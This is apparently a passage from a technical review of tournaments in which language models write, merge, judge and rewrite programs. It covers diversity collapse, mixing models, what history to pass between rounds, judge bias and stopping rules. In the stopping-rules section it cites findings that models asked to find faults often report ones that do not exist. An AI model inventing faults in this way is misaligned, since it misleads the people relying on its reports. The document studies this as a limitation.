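If only one solution in a pool of 16 is correct, it appears in four groups of four on average, each time with three wrong ones. Assuming that groups without a correct solution never produce one, the number of correct solutions tends to grow if the model produces a correct solution from more than a quarter of the groups that contain one, and tends to shrink below that rate. For groups of size K, the success rate has to exceed 1/K for the number to tend to grow. Larger groups lower this threshold, but they also put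 more wrong solutions alongside the correct one.

Merging is partly a separate skill from solving problems. Venkatraman and colleagues trained the model further on mathematics problems and puzzles. When they trained it only to solve them, repeated merging usually worked worse than with the original model. When half of the training prompts were tasks of merging four solutions, repeated merging improved on four of the five test sets. The gain was large on LiveCodeBench, a programming test set, although the training included no programming problems.

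### How merging loses correct programs

The average program improved over the ten repetitions, but the oracle score on LiveCodeBench fell by 6 to 8%. A likely reason is *diversity collapse*, a narrowing of the pool. A step shared by three of the four solutions in a group probably looks safer to the model than a step found in only one. If the model drops the unusual step, the common one takes up more of the next pool, and later merges are even more likely to keep it.

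A loss of variety in the pool is harmful when the oracle score falls too. Variety also falls when the candidates converge on a correct program, and that loss is harmless.

Venkatraman and colleagues measured variety on 30 competition mathematics problems from AIME 2025 by comparing numerical representations of the solutions' text. Variety rose sharply after the first merge and then steadily declined. Final variety was lower with larger groups and higher with larger pools. Unusual solutions therefore last longer in a large pool, but good ideas also need more rounds of merging to spread through it.

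Singh and colleagues saw the same fall. They also report that pass@1 after merging rarely exceeds the oracle score of the first pool, so repeated merging has mostly brought results closer to what perfect selection from that pool would have achieved.

*SQUEEZE EVOLVE* (Maheswaran, Lakhani et al., 2026) measured how the outcome of a merge depends on the solutions that go into it. Merging four wrong solutions never produced a correct answer on AIME 2025, and did so 3 to 9% of the time on a second mathematics contest. When all four were correct, the merge was correct 99 to 100% of the time. Merging may recover more from wrong programs, because a program can fail on one input and work on all the others. The Django repair shows that this is possible, but not how often a language model would manage it.

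### Using more than one model

Maheswaran and colleagues tried to slow the collapse with a two-model system, Squeeze Evolve. The stronger, more expensive model writes the whole first pool of solutions. In most of the experiments, the system then uses the probabilities of the words in each solution to estimate how confident a model is in each group of solutions. The cheaper model merges the high-confidence groups, and the expensive model merges the others.

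On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, pools from a single model lost variety and their oracle scores fell. Variety and oracle scores both stayed higher with two models. The results on 175 LiveCodeBench problems give a different reason to mix models: in one setting in the table, the cheaper model did roughly seven of every eight merges.

| Expensive and cheaper model | Expensive model only | Both models | Cheaper model only | Cost per problem, expensive only and both |
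|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B and 20B | 75.9% | 75.6% | 68.9% | $0.44 and $0.22 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking and Instruct | 64.2% | 62.7% | 46.1% | $0.82 and $0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B and 30B, both Instruct | 59.1% | 55.9% | 46.1% | $0.33 and $0.22 |

On code, the mixture saved money but never beat the expensive model used alone. Any extra variety it preserved did not lead to more solved problems.

The quality of the initial solutions mattered more than the merging. On AIME 2025, Maheswaran and colleagues reached 88% when a strong model wrote the initial solutions and a weak one merged them, and 65% with the roles reversed. With another pair of models on the second contest, the difference was only 4 points. A designer with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it first on good candidates.

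### Different models solve different problems

Mixing models helps only if they succeed on different problems. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, measured this with ten small open models from five families. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. On 525 Java bugs from the Defects4J collection, the best model repaired 112 and the ten together repaired 205, or 83% more. On 454 LiveCodeBench problems, the increase was smaller, from 155 to 185.

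Even a weak model can repair bugs that stronger ones miss. Among the five larger models, CodeLlama 13B repaired 47 Defects4J bugs, fewer than half as many as the best model, but those 47 included five that none of the other four could repair.

These figures count complete, working programs, so they measure what picking from a mixed pool could gain, not whether merging would add anything. Merging would add something only if the models' failed programs for the same problem worked in different parts, as in the Django case, and the study did not measure this.

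Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues then tested ways of choosing ten programs from the combined pool of 100, counting a problem as solved if any of the ten passed the tests. The table gives their results for methods that compare the programs' text and structure, and for taking the first program from each model.

| Ten programs chosen | Defects4J | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the rest of the pool | 25 | 103 |
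| Least similar to the rest of the pool | 129 | 107 |
| First program from each model | 97 | 169 |
| As different from one another as possible | 164 | 160 |
| Oracle score | 205 | 185 |

Choosing the most similar programs gave the worst result on both collections. Models often write the same wrong program, and a rule that favors agreement then selects it, a problem Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the "popularity trap". Language-model judges also often make the same mistakes.

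The drop to 25 is partly because ten programs that closely resemble the rest of the pool also resemble one another, so the shortlist may contain little more than one real attempt. A varied shortlist contains ten different attempts, which helps when a test suite can check them all but not when a tournament must return one program. Choosing for variety also did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench than taking one program from each model.

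PatchFusion also relies on agreement, yet it did well on SWE-bench, probably because its candidates were better. The best system in its Verified pool repaired 79% of the bugs, while the best small model repaired 21% of those in Defects4J. Agreement is a poor guide when most candidates are wrong, as in GenCluster's olympiad experiment. A model that merges four programs faces the same problem if it assumes that code is correct because several of them share it.

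### Seven bugs in one script

A small, informal experiment from 2026 shows what a merge can gain and lose. Four models separately repaired a script that had seven bugs and was meant to compare other models' programming skills. The best repair fully fixed four of the bugs, but every bug was fixed in at least one version. Seven models then each merged all four repairs into one script.

All seven merged scripts ran correctly in the experimenter's tests and fixed the five most important bugs, which none of the separate repairs had done. Only one of the separate repairs had corrected most of the outdated file names in the instructions, and four of the seven merges lost that correction. The lost correction was minor, but a merge could also drop an important fix if only one candidate contained it. The experiment used only one script and didn't have models repair it again from scratch, so it can't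 show how much of the improvement came from merging.

### When to merge and when to pick

Neither merging nor picking helps much if a better prompt would solve the problem. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) compared picking, refinement and a form of merging with single answers. They tested five open models on 200 programming problems, 200 chess puzzles and 200 mathematics problems. For picking, the model chose among three attempts. For merging, it wrote two attempts, revised each after seeing the other, and had a judge write the final answer from both. An automatic method improved the prompts for nearly all the procedures within the same budget limits.

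Averaged over the five models, the three procedures gained at most 4.6 points over a single answer with step-by-step reasoning on any kind of task. They used about two to four times as many tokens as a plain single answer. Improving the prompt produced a much larger gain on the 50 programming problems used to select prompts, where the accuracy of single answers rose from 20% to 82% after the new prompt specified details such as the input and output format.

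The best procedure also varied strongly from model to model, so a designer has to test both merging and picking with the model they plan to use. Leins and colleagues found no sign that the procedures helped more on harder tasks, whereas OpenDeepThink's gains came mostly on hard problems. One possible reason is that Leins and colleagues rated difficulty by human results, which are a less direct measure of a model's room to improve than its own success rate. Another is that OpenDeepThink started with 20 programs instead of two or three.

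Merging is most promising when the candidates fail on different inputs and their working parts can be separated. Two edits to different functions, as in Django, are easier to combine than two algorithms that store their data differently. Someone also has to be able to run the merged program, because a bad merge can look more thorough than either original. If one candidate already passes every available check, merging could break it for little benefit.

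Picking one candidate is safer than merging when the pool probably contains a correct program, when the candidates depend on different assumptions, or when nobody can run the merged program. It also suits work whose reviewers must know where the code came from. PatchFusion can trace each edit to a candidate, but a language model that merges freely may add code that none of the candidates contained.

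A system can also alternate between merging and selecting. Singh and colleagues added pairwise ranking to Recursive Self-Aggregation on AIME 2025. After every two merging steps, the system ranked the 16 solutions, kept the best eight and formed the next groups from those. Accuracy reached 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems, in less time than merging alone needed for a similar result. Scoring each solution separately worked less well than ranking them in pairs. Singh and colleagues did not test the combination on code. A system for code could also keep the parent programs in the pool, so that a failed merge would waste only the model calls used for it.

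## What should carry over from one round to the next?

The model that writes the next version of a program probably does best when given the current program, specific criticism of it and perhaps a short list of lessons from earlier rounds. The judge probably does best when given only the task, the programs and any test results. The evidence for both is mostly indirect, because it comes from chat, code review and mathematics. None of the code-tournament studies discussed here compares the same tournament with and without its history.

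### What a system can pass on

A language model keeps nothing between separate calls, so each round starts without earlier material unless the system puts it in the prompt. The table shows the options for program A from the median task. The program returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but the correct median is 2.5.

| Passed on | What the next writer would see |
|---|---|
| Program alone | The code, with no sign that anything is wrong |
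| Score | Program A lost three of its four comparisons |
| Critique | Program A returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4, but the median is 2.5 |
| Note | For lists of even length, average the two middle values |
| Whole conversation | All of the above, plus the reasoning that produced the mistake |

If the system passes on only the task, earlier verdicts can't influence the judge, but the model starts from scratch and may write program A again.

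A critique helps only with the program it describes, while a note can also prevent the same mistake in a program written from scratch. A wrong note can therefore do more harm than a wrong critique. If the judge had mistakenly preferred A to the correct program, it might have written a note against averaging the two middle values, which would lead every later program away from the right answer.

### What existing systems remember

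The table compares six designs. *Writer* here means the model when it produces new programs, even if the same model also judges.

| System | What the writer receives | What the judge receives | Earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDeepThink | One program and this round's critiques of it | Two programs | Dropped after each round |
| Duel-Evolve, on code | Five programs with test results, recent critiques and notes of up to 500 characters | Two programs with test results | All kept for the ranking |
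| Feedback Descent, as run for comparison with Duel-Evolve | The last 15 solutions | The new program and the current best | Only the current best is kept |
| Test-time Recursive Thinking | An earlier program, a list of lessons and a strategy | Programs, test results and the lessons | Turned into lessons |
| WATERFALL, for reward programs | One program, its full history and the leading programs | Images of the current agents' behaviour | Kept for the writer, not for the ranking |
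| Emanuel's tournament | All programs from the previous round | No separate judge | None |

None of the six passes on the whole conversation. In OpenDeepThink, Zhou and colleagues use each critique once, to rewrite the program it describes. The model therefore rewrites each program without the critiques of the others, and a fault fixed in the first round can return in the third.

*Duel-Evolve* uses a notepad to carry lessons from one round to the next. Each new program comes with short notes on edge cases, useful algorithms and running time, and the model writing a later program reads the notes from all five of its parent programs. It is prompted to use them to avoid repeating mistakes, but may return to a simpler approach. The judge doesn't see the notes. All the coding runs used the notepad, so the results don't show how much it helped.

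Duel-Evolve ranks programs using every past verdict but doesn't show those verdicts to the judge. Suppose a program survives three rounds unchanged, with four comparisons in each. The latest round alone gives 4 results for ranking it, while the full record gives 12, which cuts the standard error of its win rate from about 25 percentage points to about 14. However, a lucky early run keeps inflating a program's win rate until later results outweigh it. A rewritten program has no record, so keeping old verdicts helps least when the system replaces most of the pool.

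Triantafyllidis and colleagues separate judging from revising most strictly. Their judge compares only the agents' current behaviour. The model that revises a reward program also gets that program's history, so it can check whether its last change improved the agent's behaviour, which it couldn't tell from the current program alone.

Another way to limit memory is to summarise the candidates. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan and others, 2025), as described by Zhou and colleagues, a model writes several drafts in parallel and condenses them into a shared workspace for the next attempt. If the workspace has a fixed size, adding drafts doesn't lengthen the writer's prompt. But the summary may leave out the one unusual step that was correct, and repeated merging loses good programs in the same way.

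### Lessons in Test-time Recursive Thinking

Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, built a system around a growing list of lessons. Each round has three steps:

1. The model designs a different strategy for each new program, such as dynamic programming for one and a greedy algorithm for the other. It then writes the programs with the list of lessons in view.
2. The model writes tests, the system runs the programs on them, and the model picks the best program.
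3. The model compares each rejected program with the chosen one and adds what went wrong to the list. It can remove at most one outdated lesson per round.

Most lessons are warnings about what not to do. Zhuang and colleagues found that recording failures worked better than recording successes on 30 competition mathematics problems. Similarly, criticism helped OpenDeepThink's writer more than praise did. The list of lessons stays short. For o4-mini on programming problems, it averaged about 320 tokens, or 0.16% of the model's context limit.

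The coding experiment used 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with two programs per round for eight rounds.

| Version | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single program | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| With lessons and strategies | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| With lessons, strategies and test runs | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| Oracle score over all rounds of the full version | 78.8% | 75.4% |

Running the tests accounts for most of the gain. Lessons and strategies together added 3.0 points for o4-mini and 4.5 for o3, but Zhuang and colleagues never tested the lessons without the strategies. Those small gains can't all come from memory, because the result in the second row was chosen from 16 programs, while the first row had only one.

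In a fairer comparison, where both methods produced the same number of programs, the model was 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to produce at least one correct program with lessons and strategies than with independent attempts. This suggests that the combination helps the model find new solutions, although the strategies alone might do the same.

The full system also beat Recursive Self-Aggregation, which scored 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3. But Zhuang and colleagues ran that method with a pool of only two programs, whereas Venkatraman and colleagues used 16.

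One problem shows how a lesson might help. The task was to turn one row of zeros and ones into another, where each change carries a higher penalty when the row contains more ones. For four rounds, the model's programs failed because they never changed a digit that was already correct. By then, the list included the lesson that temporarily changing such a digit to zero could lower the penalty for other changes. In the fifth round, the model wrote a correct program that did this.

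Zhuang and colleagues count 36 problems like this, which their system eventually solved after ten independent attempts had failed. They say independent sampling could not solve these problems within a practical budget, but their system wrote up to 16 programs for each. If every program has a 5% chance of being correct, ten attempts all fail 60% of the time, and at least one of 16 succeeds 56% of the time. Some of the 36 successes may therefore be due to luck.

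Even with the lessons, the system sometimes lost programs that already worked. On 15% of all problems, the single program had been correct but the system's final choice was wrong. In another test, the model did better when it edited its previous program than when it wrote a new one from the lessons alone. Lessons are therefore a poor substitute for the program itself, which may contain working parts that the lessons leave out.

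### Evidence from long conversations

Passing on the whole conversation risks carrying over a model's mistaken early assumptions. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared giving a model all the requirements at once with revealing them over several messages. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), performance was 39% lower on average when the requirements arrived gradually. Models made assumptions early and often failed to recover from them, even after the user supplied the correct information.

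Newer models still have this problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on 627 tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, average scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B.

These losses probably overstate the danger for a tournament, where the model gets the full task at the start. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, rather than a basic lack of ability. A complete task description should narrow that gap.

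A second experiment by Li and colleagues is more relevant because it changed only the conversation history. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, but on code they fell by 13.3. Code scores probably fell because the earlier replies contained drafts of the program, and without them the model had to start again. This fits the finding that editing a program works better than rewriting it from notes.

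Because removing the replies also shortened the conversation, Li and colleagues repeated the test on 264 conversations with filler as long as the original replies. The gain was 6.8 points with the long filler and 6.9 with the short filler, so it came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the prompt.

They then removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone wrong. On average, 31.5% of the removals improved the result, 10.8% made it worse and the rest changed nothing. A reply's distance from the final request was almost unrelated to the effect of removing it. Keeping the last 15 solutions, as in the Feedback Descent comparison, therefore limits prompt length but doesn't guarantee keeping the most useful ones. Some of these effects may be due to chance, since only 43 of 60 strong effects were of the same kind in all three runs.

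Evidence from real chats also suggests that a short summary can replace much of the history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on recorded conversations that included coding requests. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those with the full history, while deleting the whole history made the answers much worse.

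In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user got code for one method of plotting complex data and then asked for a different method. When the model could see the first reply, it copied over a setting that didn't suit the new method and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. However, the researchers used GPT-5 to judge the answers, so their main results measure one model's preferences, not whether the code worked.

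### Judging code in a fresh session

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of what a judge should see. The researchers had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then checked the patches with the projects' tests. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

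AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its own patch in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The main change was that the model rated failing patches higher. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the prompt presented them as Claude's own earlier replies, so the prompt's layout alone can't explain the drop.

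This is good evidence for judging in a separate conversation, but the size of the effect may not carry over to tournaments. An AUROC of 0.99 is far above the accuracy of the judges on CodeJudgeBench, so most of the failing patches were probably easy to recognise. Khullar and colleagues also compared ratings of patches for different issues, while a tournament judge chooses between programs for the same task.

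The evidence from written reviews is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 texts, ten of which were Python programs, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for the errors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| What the reviewer saw | Python programs | All 30 texts |
|---|---|---|
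| Fresh session, text only | 40.7% | 28.6% |
| Session that produced the text | 37.0% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Session that produced the text, after a first review | 31.9% | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically reliable over all 30 texts. Song claimed in the first version of the paper that a fresh review also beat the other two, but narrowed that claim in the second version after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Language may also have affected the results, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the others wrote theirs in Korean.

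A tournament judge must be given the task, so the third row is closest to normal judging. It scored slightly below a single review in the original session, so there is no reason here to expect a large gain from a reset alone. The last row resembles a judge that is shown its own earlier verdict. Its low score suggests but doesn't prove that a second opinion is more useful when the judge hasn't been shown the first.

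A writer's notes can also mislead a judge. If program A's notes say that it fixes a fault with even-length lists, the judge may accept this without checking the code, just as small judges favoured programs labelled "refined". Test-time Recursive Thinking has this risk when it uses the list of lessons to choose between programs that pass all its tests. A mistaken lesson then affects both the programs the model writes and the one it selects.

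### Resets in long coding runs

Coding agents may work on one task for hours, and they face a similar choice when their history grows too long. Huang and colleagues report that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor drop old tool outputs, summarise early messages or let users clear the conversation. Replacing history with a summary is called *compaction*. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now compact routinely, well before the context is full.

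*AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent trained to decide when to compact its history. Compaction replaces the earlier steps with a summary and leaves the original task in the prompt unchanged. When the researchers ignored the agent's requests for compaction, it completed fewer tasks. This suggests that compaction helps, but the agent had learned to work from summaries, so it may also have struggled because long histories were unfamiliar.

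*CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that summaries of summaries gradually lose or distort details. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of preserving a particular fact, the fact survives ten rewrites only about 60% of the time. Duel-Evolve's notepad is vulnerable to this because the model rewrites it with each new program, and the coding experiment ran for 200 rounds. Test-time Recursive Thinking mostly adds lessons without rewriting the old ones, so both details and mistakes last longer. A tournament can avoid choosing between rewriting notes and accumulating them by storing every program, verdict and critique outside the prompt and retrieving an old one when needed.

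### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out how history affects a judge, researchers could take pairs of programs from the later rounds of a real tournament, each with one correct and one faulty program according to hidden tests. The same judge would see every pair in both orders under four conditions:

- only the task and the two programs
- the same, plus the earlier verdicts and critiques
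- the same, plus the writer's notes
- the same, plus irrelevant text as long as the history.

Average accuracy could hide the effect of showing a judge the earlier verdicts. Suppose those verdicts are right on 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that repeats them is also right on 80 pairs, but corrects none of the 20 mistakes. A judge without history that is right 80% of the time has the same average accuracy, but if its errors are independent of the earlier ones, it corrects about 16 of the 20 mistakes. The researchers would therefore have to report accuracy separately for pairs where the earlier verdict was right and pairs where it was wrong.

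A matching test for the writer would start from the same programs, allow the same number of calls and vary only what the model sees: the program alone, the program with new critiques, or the program with everything learned so far. Zhou and colleagues compared kinds of feedback, but only over a single rewrite, so their results don't show whether old lessons still help after several rounds. Another condition could add a deliberately false note to measure how many correct programs it breaks.

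## When should the rounds stop?

The rounds should stop when another rewrite is more likely to lose a good program than to produce a better one. On easy problems, this can be true before any rewriting. None of the studies discussed here compares stopping rules on a code tournament, so the case for any particular rule rests on arithmetic, experiments with other tasks, and comparisons between rewriting and sampling more programs.

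### Three reasons for a flat curve

Progress can level off for three reasons, each with its own check. The programs may be as good as the model can make them, the judge may no longer be able to tell them apart, or the pool may have become uniform.

To check whether the model has reached its limit, the system can write new programs in empty conversations and run them and the current leaders on tests the tournament has not used. If the leaders pass, the work is probably finished. If the leaders and the new programs all fail the same tests, more rounds of the same kind are unlikely to help.

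van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, give an example of programs that had little room left to improve. They studied systems in which language models repeatedly rewrite optimisation algorithms. On the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, one system found a near-optimal method within its first 20 evaluations and never improved on it. Ordinary software scored every program, so a weak judge can't explain the flat curve.

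To test the judge, the system can plant a small fault in a copy of the leading program and see whether the judge prefers the original. Failing this test is a clear warning, but passing is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable, since planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. The system can also rank the same pool again with more comparisons. Zhou and colleagues think OpenDeepThink stalled in its second round because the candidates had become too similar for four comparisons each to separate them. Adding comparisons helps only up to a point, and the gains in GenCluster's olympiad tournament had mostly levelled off at ten matches.

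The system can detect a uniform pool by running all the programs on the same varied inputs and counting the different behaviours. If there is only one behaviour, the programs may all be right or may all share a mistake, so this check also needs tests or a fresh batch for comparison. Maheswaran and colleagues explain the shared mistakes by noting that a system without an outside check can only amplify solutions the model can already recognise and reproduce.

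When the curve comes from a judge, its points may not be comparable across rounds, because Bradley–Terry strengths are relative. The leader's strength in round five can't be compared with the leader's strength in round one unless some program competes in both rounds. Keeping the first round's winner as a permanent opponent meets this requirement. If the round-five leader doesn't beat that program, the four rounds since may have produced no improvement, even if the curve rose.

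### The break-even point

Suppose the system rewrites a program and the judge then chooses between the old version and the new one. The new version is better with probability q, worse with probability r, and otherwise equal. The judge picks the better version with probability a. The round gains something when the new version is better and the judge accepts it, and loses something when the new version is worse and the judge accepts it anyway. It therefore helps, on average, only while

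qa > r(1 − a)

which is the same as a > r / (q + r). If 10% of rewrites are better and 5% are worse, any judge that is right more than a third of the time will do. If 2% are better and 6% are worse, the judge has to be right more than 75% of the time.

As the programs improve, q falls and r rises. In the feedback experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one rewrite corrected 24.2% of the wrong programs and broke 3.1% of the correct ones. If p is the share of programs that are correct, then q = 0.242(1 − p) and r = 0.031p. The table applies these rates to different starting values of p.

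| Share already correct | Rewrites that fix a program (q) | Rewrites that break one (r) | Judge accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.1% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 54% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 71% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 93% |

With no judge, so that every rewrite replaces its original, the share correct settles at the 89% threshold from the feedback experiment. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, it settles where qa equals r(1 − a), at

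(0.242 × 0.8) / (0.242 × 0.8 + 0.031 × 0.2) ≈ 97%

The judge raises the share of programs that are eventually correct, but it slows progress because it also rejects a fifth of the successful repairs. If 20% of the programs are correct at the start, accepting every rewrite would raise the share to 62% after three rounds, while the 80% judge would raise it to only 57%. The judge produces the higher share from the eighth round on. At these rates, an 80% judge improves on automatic acceptance in a given round only once about two thirds of the programs are correct. A system that runs only two or three rounds on a hard problem might therefore do better to accept every rewrite and save its comparisons for the final choice, provided that it keeps the originals.

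The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate whether the rewrite is better or worse. A judge that favours longer code may accept 95% of good rewrites but also half of the bad ones, and the share correct would then settle at about 94%. If every rewrite added code, a judge that accepted every longer version would bring the share correct back to 89%.

### Why real runs settle lower

The 24.2% is an average over 64 olympiad problems, and programs that are still wrong after a repair attempt tend to be harder to fix than average. Suppose that half of the wrong programs can be repaired, with a 48.4% chance per rewrite, and the other half never can. The first round repairs 24.2% of the wrong programs, as in the experiment. Most of the remaining programs can't be repaired, so the second round fixes only 16% of them and the third only 10% of what is left, even though the model and its feedback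 are no worse than before.

This would make the first round of rewriting bring the largest gain, as Zhou and colleagues observed. It also fits their finding that rewriting almost never produced a correct program for problems that started without one. If a fifth of the problems are like this, a process that solves 97% of the others solves only 78% overall.

Over a few rounds, slow repair has almost the same effect as none. On a problem where a rewrite has a 2% chance of correcting a wrong program, the formula with an 80% judge predicts that, starting from zero, about 5% of programs would be correct after three rounds. The share would eventually reach 72%, but getting halfway there would take about 31 rounds.

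Judges are less accurate on hard problems and repeat many of their mistakes, so a faulty rewrite that wins once because it looks thorough will probably win again.

### Five stopping rules

| Rule | The rounds end when | Main weakness | Evidence from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | A preset count is reached | Easy and hard tasks get the same effort | Common in code experiments, but rarely compared with other rules |
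| Unchanged winner | The same version wins several times running | A judge that guesses also produces repeat winners | Tested as part of a larger method |
| No improvement reported | The model finds nothing more to fix | Models may stop too soon or invent faults | No direct test |
| Overlapping intervals | The new leader is not measurably stronger than the old one | With few comparisons, nearly all intervals overlap | Used to drop weak programs, not to end the rounds |
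| Stable committee verdicts | The judges' agreement is high or stops changing | Judges can agree on a mistake | No direct test |

A fixed number of rounds is simple to apply but wastes calls on easy tasks. OpenDeepThink spent another 225 calls on each of the 53 easy problems after its first choice had already solved them all. Stopping at that choice would have saved more than a fifth of all the calls in the experiment and still solved all 53. The first round of rewriting took about 290 extra calls for each additional problem solved among the hard problems, compared with about 2,750 among the medium ones.

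A system has no labels for how hard each task is, but it can run the first pool of programs on varied inputs and compare their behavior. If 19 of 20 programs behave identically, the task is probably easy, or the programs share an error that more rounds from the same model are unlikely to remove.

*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) builds its method around stopping when the winner no longer changes. In each pass, one model call criticises the current version, another revises it, and a third merges the current and revised versions. Three judges with no access to the history then rank all three versions, each giving three points to first place, two to second and one to third. The current version wins ties, and the process ends when it has won twice in a row.

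They chose to stop after two consecutive wins, based on 17 runs. In 94% of those runs, a later pass replaced the winner, so stopping after one win would have been premature. All 17 reached two consecutive wins, after 3.9 passes on average. Requiring three doubled the cost, and 24% of the runs never reached three, while 47% never reached four.

A later version that replaces an earlier one isn't necessarily better. In one writing task, the rule would have stopped at pass 15. A panel of seven judges compared that version with the one from pass 25, and six preferred the earlier one. If the judges had chosen at random, six or more would have preferred the earlier version about 6% of the time. Seven judges built on similar models also provide less evidence than seven independent judges would.

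Under this rule, the process can also stop because the judges' rankings are unreliable rather than because the program is good. If the three judges ranked the versions at random, the current version would win about 40% of passes, because it wins ties, and the process would end after about nine passes on average. The five main writing tasks took between 10 and 28 passes. Judges that consistently favored new or longer versions could keep a run going much longer, even if every change made the program worse.

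Autoreason was also tested on code, using 150 problems from CodeContests. With Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and weaker model, it solved 40%, compared with 31% for choosing the best of six samples on the same budget. With Haiku 4.5, every strategy solved 60% on hidden tests, although Autoreason had gained 4 points on the visible ones. A stopping rule based on the visible tests would therefore have counted a gain that didn't carry over to the hidden tests. These results cover the whole method, so they don't show how much its own stopping rule contributed.

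A model asked to find problems usually reports some, whether or not they exist. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent list this tendency among the reasons that repeated revision makes good work worse. A loop that stops only when the judge reports no faults may therefore run until its budget is gone.

Models that can decide when to stop tend to stop too early. In *RefineBench* (2025), which measures how well models revise their own answers, most stopped after three or four turns even though the best score was still below 32%. Commercial reasoning models stopped sooner than open ones. Continuing might not have helped them much, since self-revision changed most models' scores in science and mathematics by only −1.2 to +2.5 points. The benchmark isn't specific to code, but it gives little reason to treat a model's judgment that nothing is left to improve as evidence that a program works.

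**Overlapping intervals.** This rule stops the rounds when random error could explain the new leader's advantage over the old one. If the judge prefers the new leader 70% of the time, about 20 independent comparisons are needed before a 95% interval excludes 50%. At 60%, about 92 are needed. OpenDeepThink uses four comparisons per program within its rounds. With so few, the intervals would nearly always overlap, and the rule would end most runs after one round whether or not the programs were improving. An overlap means only that the system has not detected a gain, so there may still be one.

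**Stable committee verdicts.** Most work on adaptive stopping concerns debates, in which several models propose answers and criticise each other's answers. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) notes that earlier systems fixed the number of rounds, at two in the original work and three to five later. In its method, a judge scores the debaters' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round, and a sequential probability ratio test is used to determine whether to continue.

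That test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up evidence as it arrives. For each score, the system calculates how much more likely it would be if the debate had converged than if it had not, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The debate counts as converged when the total reaches

ln((1 − β) / α)

where α is the accepted chance of declaring convergence wrongly and β the accepted chance of missing it. With both at 5%, the threshold is ln 19, or 2.94. If each round's score is three times as likely under convergence, each adds 1.10 and the debate stops after the third round.

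The guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold across rounds of debate, because each round's answers build on the last. The paper also states explicitly that the rule controls cost and doesn't improve an answer. For a code tournament, the larger worry is that judges share many of their errors, so a verdict may be stable because they all make the same mistake.

*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide when a debate ends and to give the final answer, and tests the two roles separately. With Llama 3.1 8B debating questions from five collections, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, the full method averaged 57.3%. Using the trained model only to choose the answer after three fixed rounds gave 51.9%. Using it only to stop the debate gave 52.3% when a majority vote chose the answer and 54.1% when an ordinary model judge did. The full method was best or tied for best on every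 collection. If the same holds for code, better stopping will do little for a tournament whose final selection is poor.

### What repeated rewriting does to code

Programs tend to become longer and more complex as models rewrite them. Van Stein and colleagues found this on three kinds of optimisation task, using older models such as GPT-4o, and the growth was most consistent in one family of systems. Greater complexity went with better performance on two of the tasks, but simpler programs did better on the travelling-salesperson problem.

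Growth alone is therefore a poor signal for stopping. On the travelling-salesperson task, though, one system's programs grew steadily more complex while no measured feature of the code was strongly related to performance. Van Stein and colleagues conclude that the model could not find helpful changes. In a judge tournament, the same run could look like progress because many judges favour thorough-looking code.

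In an informal experiment described by Willison (2025) in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them*, Max Woolf gave Claude a Python task and kept replying "write better code". The program became faster as Claude began using specialised numerical libraries, but some versions introduced new bugs, and the code drifted towards the wordy style of large corporate software. Woolf never specified what "better" meant, and a tournament prompt is similarly vague if it calls for improvement without naming a fault.

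Longer projects show a similar decline. In SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the code became wordier and worse structured over time in most runs. Asking for good quality improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. Some growth was unavoidable because the agents had to meet new requirements at each step. A tournament that rewrites a program for one fixed task may cause less decline. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent also cite work by Shukla and others that found that security worsened over repeated refinement.

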